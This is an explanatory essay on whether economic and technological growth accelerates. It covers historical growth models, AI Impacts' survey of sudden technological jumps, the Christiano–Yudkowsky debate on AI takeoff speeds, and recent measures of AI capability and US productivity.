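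The mechanism depends on an idea taking the same effort to invent whether a thousand people use it or a billion. It applies to the connected world as a whole, not to each country separately. Belgium, for example, is rich because it can use technology that was mostly invented elsewhere.

The table compares Kremer's population data with this prediction. The last column assumes that growth is proportional to population and sets the proportion to match 1900. The last row uses United Nations figures.

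| Starting year | Population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth if proportional to population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% | 0.002% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% | 0.14% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1750 | 720 | 0.45% | 0.37% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% | 2.3% |
| 2000 | 6,100 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

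The match is rough but covers a 750-fold increase in population between 10,000 BC and 1960. After that it fails quickly.

Kremer's second test uses societies that had no contact with each other. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. The larger a region's starting population, the more advanced its technology was when Europeans arrived. The people of Flinders Island had died out by then. This test is the more convincing of the two because it doesn't need accurate growth rates for ancient times. But it has only five cases, and the regions differed in other ways that could matter, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

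A LessWrong commenter who proposed a similar theory worried that China was a counterexample, since it was populous but technologically stagnant for centuries. Kremer argues that poverty may reduce each person's chance of inventing something, so a crowded, poor country can invent less than a smaller, richer one. Technological progress can still accelerate for the world as a whole, because in his model population grows in response to better technology and income per person stays the same.

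The theory also works if each person adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate is then proportional to roughly $p^{2/3}$, so population still reaches infinity in finite time. Philippon's finding that productivity now grows by constant amounts is therefore compatible with an earlier acceleration, provided people once had more children when productivity rose.

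### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000) examined whether the high American share prices of the time could be rational if growth was about to become much faster. He fitted a very long series of world output with a sequence of roughly exponential growth modes. In the round figures he has used since, the foraging economy doubled about every 250,000 years, the farming economy about every 1,000 years and the industrial economy about every 15 years.

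Growth was far faster in each new mode than in the one before. Hanson inferred that another mode could appear within a century and that output might then double in weeks or days. This forecast is very uncertain because it is based on only two earlier jumps. His model also describes growth as a function of the date and doesn't explain what makes a new mode begin.

### Roodman's random histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), the economist David Roodman models growth as depending on both the size of the economy and chance. He fits the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In 1990 prices, the first estimate is $1.6 billion a year, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400, and the last is $73.6 trillion. He estimates that $B$, the exponent relating the growth rate to output, is about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the expected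 growth rate by about 46%.

He then adds random shocks, whose effects build up. A plague shrinks the economy, which slows later growth, while an early invention makes later developments come sooner. When he simulated 20 histories from 10,000 BC, one had exploded by 3000 BC, and others still had not by AD 5000.

Starting from actual output in 2019, David Roodman's model gives 2047 as the median date at which world output becomes infinite, with a margin of 16 years. His colleague Tom Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model also gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043, compared with about 3% recently.

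Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite, since the time new technologies take to spread is enough to prevent it. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up to his model, the simulated boom ended in a collapse. He takes the result to mean that the world economy is unstable and could change dramatically in either direction.

He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing the next actual figure with many simulated ones. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly across the simulated range. But the figures for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. The model therefore underestimates growth during the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth, and the second error matters more for a forecast that starts in 2019.

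Roodman shows that a model that predicts infinite output can follow from ordinary growth theory once people can invest in technology, so it need not be the result of careless curve-fitting. Suppose labour, capital, skills and technology all start at 1, output is 1, and people invest enough to add one year's output to each of the four over a generation. Each input then doubles to 2. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output grows 4-fold, to 4. In the next generation each input rises by 4 to 6, and output grows 9-fold, to 36. If technology had stayed at 1, output would have only doubled each generation.

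Standard models avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however large the economy is. That assumption fits the leading economies of the past century well, but it can't explain why growth became so much faster than it was in the Middle Ages.

### When the acceleration stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by more than half. Growth in output per person peaked at about the same time. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output per person grew by 1.3% a year in 1870–1913, 0.9% in 1913–50, 2.9% in 1950–73 and 1.4% in 1973–2001.

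These peaks fall near the middle of the eighty years from 1930 to 2010, so comparing the two halves can hide the change. World population grew by a factor of 1.86 in 1930–70 and 1.89 in 1970–2010, but its growth rate rose from about 1.1% to 2% by 1970 and then fell to about 1.2% by 2010.

In Kremer's account, population growth eventually slows because people get richer. Population takes time to respond to better technology, so when technology improves fast enough, income per person rises. Above a certain income, people start having fewer children. Economists give several reasons for this. When fewer children die, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. When wages rise, especially for women, parents give up more income to care for children. When schooling raises earnings, parents may prefer to spend more on each of a smaller number of children. Better contraception also helped.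 These changes mostly happened at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

This change broke the loop in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas. A reader in a forum discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* argued that this is not very puzzling, because models of early growth usually stop working at some point, and in this case we know which assumption failed.

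The break also helps explain how growth could accelerate over millennia yet be steady in modern rich countries. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. In the earlier model of research, where ideas get harder to find, technology grows at a constant rate only if the number of researchers does too. When more output leads to more people, the number of researchers can grow ever faster, and so can technology. Without that link, growth is steady at best and slows if the number of researchers grows more slowly.

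Falling birth rates can't explain the sudden drop in growth in the 1970s. In Maddison's figures, growth in total world output fell from 4.9% a year in 1950–73 to about 3.1% in 1973–2001. Slower population growth accounts for only about 0.3 percentage points of that fall, and slower growth in output per person for the other 1.5. Fewer births in 1970 could hardly have reduced the number of inventors before the 1990s. The effect of lower birth rates on research should come later and last longer. The end of catch-up in Europe and Japan and the drop in American TFP growth better explain the timing.

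The atmospheric scientist Timothy Garrett puts the change at a similar date, using a very different method. In *Long-run evolution of the global economy* (2015), he treats civilisation as a heat engine and divides each year's world output by the sum of all past output. He calls the growth of this ratio the innovation rate and finds that it fell from around 4% a year in 1950 to almost nothing by about 2010. He thinks large discoveries of fossil fuels caused the mid-century surge.

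The name "innovation rate" is misleading, because by this definition the rate will be zero in any economy that grows at a constant percentage rate for long enough, however inventive its people are. His result is therefore evidence that world output stopped accelerating, but not that innovation stopped.

### Falling growth across doublings

In the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano argues that forty or fifty years of slower growth may be too short to matter in a record of 12,000 years. He measures history in doublings of world output instead of years. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took a thousand years, and those after it took about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The shortest, at 15 years, ended in 1975, and the next took 20. By this measure, the slowdown had lasted only about two doublings when he wrote, and he thought the safest bet was that acceleration would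 eventually resume.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher who is sceptical of a coming growth explosion, also counts in doublings but argues the opposite. World output has doubled about three times since 1960, while its growth rate has fallen from over 5% a year in the 1960s to about 3% in the 2010s. Until then, he argues, growth had always been clearly faster after three doublings. A commenter on Christiano's post makes the same argument and adds that it holds over the four doublings since 1955.

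This is a good reply to the claim that the slowdown is too short to count, but Vinding himself treats it as weak evidence. Ancient history may also contain a near-precedent. In Kremer's figures, population nearly doubled twice between 1000 BC and AD 400, from 50 million to 190 million, while its growth rate fell from 0.14% a year to 0.03%. Growth later recovered and reached new highs. Before 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so world output probably followed a similar path. Whether the recent decline is unprecedented therefore depends on how reliable the ancient figures are.

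### How much the ancient data can show

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, argues that the early estimates can't be trusted very far. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older trend rather than being a single transition from slow to fast growth.

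Agreement between datasets is weak evidence that they are accurate. The economist Brad De Long, whose output series Hanson and Christiano both used, warns on Equitable Growth that similar population estimates from different authorities aren't necessarily correct. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in De Long's output series also rises with the size of the economy. This finding adds little evidence for the period before 1800, because the output figures for those centuries largely reflect the population figures.

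Whether Kremer's population data show growth speeding up or slowing down can depend on a single estimate. Population rose from 170 million in the year 1 to 425 million in 1500, a factor of 2.5. Growth at that rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied the population by 450, but the data show an increase of only about 42 times, so growth must have sped up. However, the true population in the year 1 could easily have been 50% higher, at 255 million. In that case, the same calculation gives an increase of 30 times, compared with 64 times in the revised data, and growth would have slowed down.

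Slate Star Codex's *1960* claims that an ancient Egyptian economist with modern methods could have predicted infinite growth around the early twenty-first century. But the economist would also have needed the same figures, which are largely modern guesses.

Garfinkel also fitted a growth rule to the population data up to 1700 and found that $B$ was probably between −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, which would mean that growth was exponential until the Industrial Revolution. It also includes positive values such as 0.3 and 0.4, which would still imply infinite population in finite time. Roodman replied that much of the critique tests whether $B$ equals 1, when any value above zero has this implication.

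Christiano accepted, at least provisionally, that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too uncertain to show acceleration. But he thought the case for continuous acceleration was still mostly intact. He argued that a single growth rule with random noise deserves more initial trust than a series of separate growth modes because it has fewer parameters. He also thought the single rule fitted the better data since 1500 much more closely than sudden jumps do.

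Garfinkel replied that a single transition lasting several centuries would produce a similar curve. Part of the early growth after 1500 may also have had a one-off cause, since American crops such as maize and potatoes let farmers in Europe and Asia feed more people.

He finds a single transition more plausible partly because most economic historians do. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, although China had about 30 times as many people. Before it, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much they could produce. Institutions can also have a huge effect on growth, independently of population. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history. These are good reasons to think that population was not the only limit on growth, but they don't show that it was unimportant.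 In a model with as much randomness as Roodman's, the breakthrough could also well happen in a small country.

The economic historian Anton Howes added that each invention has a limited effect, because its users eventually run out of places to apply it. Growth looks smooth when many gains overlap and stagnant when they are far apart. The effect of a gain on total output also depends on the size of the industry. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because the economy was mostly farming, and great advances in farming hardly raise it today. World output is therefore an imperfect guide to the pace of invention in any period, including the years after 1970.

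Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, describes the historical data as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. That seems fair for the record as a whole, but some parts of it are much more reliable than others. It is well established that growth rates rose between 1500 and the 1960s and have fallen since, but growth may not have accelerated before 1500.

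If growth has jumped twice, with farming and then with industry, it could jump again, and Garfinkel thinks at least one more jump is more likely than not. The older mechanism could cause one only if more output again produced more inventors, through larger families or, as some forecasters expect, through AI.

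## Sudden jumps in single technologies

Total output combines gains from many technologies, so it is a poor guide to how often a single one jumps suddenly. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched for such jumps directly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators.

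### How the search worked

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how researchers gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched online images for graphs with abrupt changes, and offered rewards, which Discover reported as $50 to $500 for a strong example. They then looked for historical data and set aside cases where they found too little.

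For each new record in a trend, they asked how long the earlier trend would have taken to reach it. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress. Five years have passed since the last record, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend was exponential, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences:

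$$J = \frac{\ln(m_2/m_1)}{r} - (t_2-t_1), \qquad r = \frac{\ln(m_1/m_0)}{t_1-t_0}$$

Here $J$ is the size of the jump in years, $m_0$ is the value at the start of the trend, $m_1$ is the last record before the jump, $m_2$ is the new record, and the $t$'s are their dates.

The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was worth at least 100 years and moderate if it was worth 10 to 100. They also judged whether each one was robust, meaning a clear break from a well-established trend. Without this check, sparse data can produce many false jumps. For example, their figures for book production include only one value every 50 or 100 years, so a value a century ahead of the trend isn't very surprising.

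They found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large, caused by 63 events. Only ten events caused a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | 8,500 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Ship size | 400 |
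| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 500 |
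| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

At least one jump of this kind occurred in 32% of the trends. Grace (2020) calculates in *Discontinuous progress in history* that such jumps happened about once per thousand years in the average trend but accounted for 14% of all the progress.

### The nuclear bomb

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) compares explosives by their relative effectiveness, the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. Gunpowder, from around the year 800, has a value of about 0.5. Hexanitrobenzene, the best chemical explosive before nuclear weapons, has a value of 1.85. Relative effectiveness grew by a factor of 3.7 between 800 and 1942, or about 0.115% a year, doubling roughly every 605 years.

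Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, scores about 4,500, even though its weight includes the casing and machinery. Putting these numbers into the formula gives:

$$J = \frac{\ln(4500/1.85)}{0.001146} - 3 \approx 6{,}800 \text{ years}$$

The exact number means little because it depends on the assumed trend. An exponential that leaves out gunpowder still gives more than 3,000 years, and a straight line through the same points gives about 3.8 million. But the jump is enormous under all these trends. AI Impacts attributes it mainly to physics, since nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Grace adds that physicists understood the possibility only after it was already worth a huge effort, and that the Manhattan Project then spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

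The cost of explosive power shows no such jump. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including development costs, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400 in 1920. These estimates are rough, because the bomb's price comes from what its pilot told an admiral just before take-off, and the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. But such errors are very unlikely to hide an improvement by a factor of thousands.

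### Penicillin

Even penicillin produced no jump in the trend of deaths from syphilis, one of the main diseases it treated. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) reports that American syphilis deaths fell quickly in the 1940s but were never as much as ten years ahead of the earlier trend. The largest departure was five years and came around 1940, but even in June 1942 there was only enough American penicillin to treat ten patients. Reported syphilis cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, also without a jump.

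However, deaths respond slowly to a new cure. *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015* (Peterman and Kidd) reports that before penicillin, syphilis killed 10% of patients within 40 years of infection, so even a perfect drug would have lowered deaths gradually.

The share of patients cured is a more direct measure. The older treatment, with arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of patients who completed it. But it took about a year and had serious side effects, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough of it. Early American success rates for penicillin were 60% to 85%, and nearly everyone could finish the course, which took about eight days. Out of 100 people who started treatment, the old drugs would therefore have cured about 23 and penicillin 60 to 85.

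That is roughly a threefold gain, although the studies may have defined a cure differently. The gain may not count as a discontinuity, because treatment had already been improving quickly. The first arsenic drug, introduced in 1910, had replaced mercury, which poisoned many patients. AI Impacts found no data good enough to measure that earlier trend, so penicillin may have caused a jump in how well treatment worked, though it did not cause a sudden drop in deaths.

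### Which measures jump

Jumps were far more common in some kinds of measure than in others.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature of a product, such as ship size | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Technical feature, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Performance of a product, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
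| Other | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A feature is something desirable that isn't the main purpose of the product. The Great Eastern, designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it wasn't much more useful. Its owners never filled its holds and lost money on it for years. The first transatlantic telegraph was a great advance for short messages, but it took 16 hours to send 98 words. Grace notes that a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

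The size of a jump also depends on the shape of the assumed trend. British warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve. If we expect ships in general to follow that curve, the Great Eastern was 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend instead of about 400.

By this method, a slow field also needs a much smaller improvement to have a large discontinuity. Chemical explosives doubled in effectiveness every 605 years, so a new one only 12% better than the last would have been a century ahead of its time. At the pace of Moore's law, a chip a century ahead would need about a million billion times as many transistors per unit of area. A field already improving quickly, as computing has been, will almost never have a large discontinuity by this definition.

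The biggest limitation is that AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed to have jumped. It therefore treats the 32% figure as a loose upper bound on the chance that an ordinary technology will jump. Even that bound is uncertain, because AI Impacts examined some trends for only part of their history and could have missed jumps.

### Before and after 1970

Three of the ten large, robust events fall in 1930–1970 and one in 1970–2010. Including the moderate ones raises the counts to five and two. The added events are a British jet's airspeed record in 1956, metal pellets that a rocket launched into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa, a Dubai skyscraper that reached its full height in 2009.

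These numbers are too small to show that jumps became rarer. If each of the seven events had been equally likely to fall in either period, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. Including the less certain jumps gives roughly 13 events before 1970 and 10 after. The data also cover less of the later period, since the airspeed data stop in 1976 and the superconductor data in 1993. The definition also makes jumps less likely to count in the later period, when some of the most important technologies were improving fastest. We can't tell from these data which forty years had more sudden jumps, but they give no sign that jumps were becoming more common.

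### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the historical record

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises a debate in which Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky drew opposite lessons for AI from this kind of history. Christiano argues that when people can build something impressive, they could usually have built a slightly worse but still useful version a little earlier. He points to ships, computers and chess programs, which mostly improved step by step. Grace found the chess record so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend in 2008 stands out. Christiano doesn't think history rules out a sudden change, and he gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

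He expects sudden changes mainly in qualities that nobody is trying to improve. Companies will try hard to make AI useful, so he thinks its usefulness should rise fairly smoothly. The breakdown by kind of measure gives him limited support, since features jumped often and performance rarely did, but only six trends measured performance. Only three trends measured overall value, including costs, and none of them jumped. Grace warns that these were especially hard to measure, so the researchers could have missed a jump.

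Yudkowsky answers that progress may look smooth in hindsight, once someone has found the right measure to plot, while the effects people care about arrive suddenly. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its rise from 66 to 200 transforms society, although the rate of progress hasn't changed.

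Transatlantic flight is a real example. In 1903 the Wright brothers' aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners, but only for a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes then improved steadily in speed and range, but they didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when one flew the whole way without stopping, about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Four of the ten large, robust events involve the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a new method can't set a record until it can make the whole crossing.

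Jumps at thresholds like this can sometimes be predicted. An unpowered missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one to do so was bound to break the record by a wide margin. Grace thinks someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted that jump. This partly answers Yudkowsky, since people can use a smooth trend to anticipate a jump if they know which trend to watch and where the threshold lies, though neither is obvious in advance for AI.

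Yudkowsky also argues that some inventions are new kinds of things rather than better versions of old ones. His examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane, the nuclear bomb and Bitcoin. The aeroplane is a weak example, because the first ones that worked were of little practical use and took years to improve. The bomb is a much stronger example, because no weaker nuclear weapon came before it and it suddenly allowed a single aircraft to destroy a city. Its cost per ton of explosive power was unremarkable, but that mattered less than how much one bomb could destroy.

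His other main example comes from evolution. The step from monkeys to chimpanzees and the step from chimpanzees to humans each involved roughly four times as many neurons, but only the second led to science and cities. Christiano replies that natural selection wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or develop technology, so a small change could produce a large gain in those abilities. AI developers are unlikely to neglect useful abilities for so long. This seems a good reason not to rely much on the comparison with evolution, but it doesn't apply to the bomb, whose developers were directly trying to increase destructive power.

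Christiano has the better case on how often jumps happen, because even a search designed to find them found few that were large and robust, and most of those were in measures other than overall performance. But Yudkowsky's argument requires only one jump, which could come from steady progress towards a threshold, as with flight, or from a new physical principle, as with the atomic bomb.

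## AI progress and its economic effects since 2012

Measurements of AI can show whether its progress has been steady, accelerating or sudden. People often date the current wave to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. According to Globaia, a group that charts global trends, the computing power used to train AI models has grown roughly fourfold a year since 2010. Computing power measures the effort put into AI, and the two best-known measures of what AI can do begin later, in 2019 and December 2021.

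### Epoch AI's capabilities index

AI researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A single benchmark is useful for only a few years, because scores stop rising once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research institute, therefore combines more than fifty benchmarks into one index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together:

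$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $d$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If $a$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%, one a unit better should score 73%, and one two units better should score 88%. Scores from models tested on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one put the two benchmarks on the same scale, so a model from 2026 can be compared with one from 2023 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

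Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic, June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) scores 150. The scale has no true zero, so percentage growth in the index is meaningless, and acceleration can only mean that the number of points gained per year rises. As with chess ratings, a steady gain in points already means exponential growth in the odds of success.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. The earlier rate is much less certain. Epoch urges caution about estimates from before 2023, and even its range for GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, is 115 to 133, which is wider than two years of progress at the earlier rate.

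The speed-up roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for other models.

The latest score could be the start of a faster rise. Globaia reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, 24 points above GPT-5 after fifteen months, or about 19 points a year. But one model is weak evidence of a new trend, and Epoch recalculates the index as it adds models and benchmarks. GPT-4's score, for example, was 126 in an earlier version and is now 122.

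### One speed-up or continuing acceleration

With so few years of data, a single speed-up in 2024 is hard to distinguish from a continuing acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tries to do so by fitting eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four measures of AI ability. As Philippon did for productivity, it judges the curves by how well they predict later data, mainly over the following six months.

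Progress sped up on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, a combined mathematics score, and the logarithm of the task lengths described below. A pair of straight lines fitted these three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line roughly two to three times as steep. This favours a one-time speed-up from a change of method over ever-faster progress. But several upward-bending curves also predicted well, so the test can't rule out continuing acceleration.

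The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools. Only about a year of its data comes from before reasoning models, so a speed-up would have been hard to detect. Still, the three measures that showed a speed-up consist mostly of programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields automatically, which lets developers train models by rewarding correct answers. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check.

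### The length of tasks AI can complete

Task length has a true zero. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimates each model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed human experts on a set of tasks and compared their times with the success rates of AI models. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

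A simple model shows why horizons might grow exponentially. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work. It will complete a 69-minute task about half the time. If developers halve the error rate, the horizon doubles to about 139 minutes. If they keep halving it at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially.

The 2025 study found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a revised set of tasks and found shorter doubling times for recent years.

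| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| 2023 to January 2026, revised tasks | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 to January 2026, revised tasks | 89 days | 17 times |

This is acceleration in the economist's sense, but its size is uncertain. Few models set records in the two years since 2024, so one or two strong results can change the doubling time a lot. METR also lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026. Globaia gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, using data up to April 2026. Epoch estimates that the horizon's growth sped up by only 40%, beginning in October 2024.

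The horizon has also become harder to measure. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that a model can do and others that it can't. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it hard to put an upper limit on its ability. METR estimated this model's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end is below the previous record of about 6 hours.

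METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best model had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026. The chart therefore can't show whether the acceleration continued through the rest of that year. The tasks are also well defined and self-contained, as Lee points out, whereas much office work depends on other people and has goals that change.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

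Official statistics show faster growth in output per hour since 2019, but not a steady rise during the AI boom. The table combines Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) with annual revisions from *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet.

| Period | Growth in US nonfarm output per hour |
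|---|---|
| 2007–19, yearly average | 1.5% |
| Since late 2019, yearly average | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Productivity growth in a single quarter can be much higher than growth for the whole year. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, meaning that it would rise by that much if the quarter's pace lasted a year. According to FinanzNachrichten's *U.S. Labor Productivity Surges Much More Than Expected In Q3* (2026), the annual rates for the second and third quarters of 2025 were 4.1% and 4.9%, but growth for the whole year was only 2.3%. Quarterly figures are also subject to large revisions. The Bureau raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%.

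Even average productivity growth since 2019 is below the 2.8% a year of 1995–2004, when computers were spreading through offices. It is about 0.7 points higher than in 2007–19, and economists disagree about how much of a gain that size AI could produce. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years, about 4.6%, by an average cost saving of about 14%. This gave a total TFP gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) but read the evidence on tasks and savings more favourably. Their median estimate was 0.68 points a year, ten times as high.

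Aghion and Bunel's figure matches the extra growth since 2019, but the timing is wrong for AI to be the main cause. The period began three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Growth was also faster in 2024 than in 2025 or the year to late 2026, although firms used AI more in the later years. AI may have added a few tenths of a point to growth, but this effect can't be distinguished in the aggregate figures from the after-effects of the pandemic or from ordinary variation. The figures also include the effect of extra capital, such as new data centres.

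### How many firms use AI

The effect may be modest partly because most American firms still don't use AI. In Census Bureau surveys, the share that used it to produce goods or services rose from under 4% in late 2023 to nearly 10% two years later. The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). The two series shouldn't be joined, because the change in wording makes adoption appear to double suddenly. Both series also count a firm that tried a chatbot once the same as one that has rebuilt its operations around AI.

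Spending on AI has grown much faster than the number of firms using it. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This acceleration could have happened without any single company's growth speeding up. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased.

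Suppose one company starts with revenue of 9 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second, and the rate keeps rising towards 10-fold, although each company's growth rate is constant. Any total that combines fast-growing and slow-growing parts can accelerate in the same way.

### More code but not as many releases

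Even where people use AI heavily, their finished output can rise much less than their activity. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026.

Programmers must also decide what to build, review one another's work and test the result. If coding takes up a share $c$ of the work and becomes $s$ times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by:

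$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-c)+c/s}$$

A 180% increase makes $s$ equal to 2.8. If coding is 36% of the work, the work overall goes 1.3 times as fast, which matches the rise in releases. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The calculation is crude, because more code isn't the same as faster coding, but it shows that the two findings are compatible.

Some of the extra code may also be worth less. One participant in a discussion of a post by METR researcher Thomas Kwa suggests that AI lets people test more product ideas in code but find good ones about as often as before. If so, counting lines of code would greatly overstate progress. Downloads are a stricter measure, but they are limited by how much time people have to try new software.

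### Electric motors and the delay before productivity rises

Electricity also took a long time to raise productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared its slow effect with that of computers. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity did not surge until the following decade.

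David argued that the delay was mostly rational. Factory owners had little reason to scrap a working steam engine. Those who did switch often began by using one large electric motor to turn the old overhead shafts, which saved some fuel but left the layout unchanged. The large gains came only with a separate motor for each machine and the new layouts this allowed. Those layouts required new factories, and architects and engineers who knew how to design them. David attributed about half of the speed-up in manufacturing TFP growth in the 1920s to this change.

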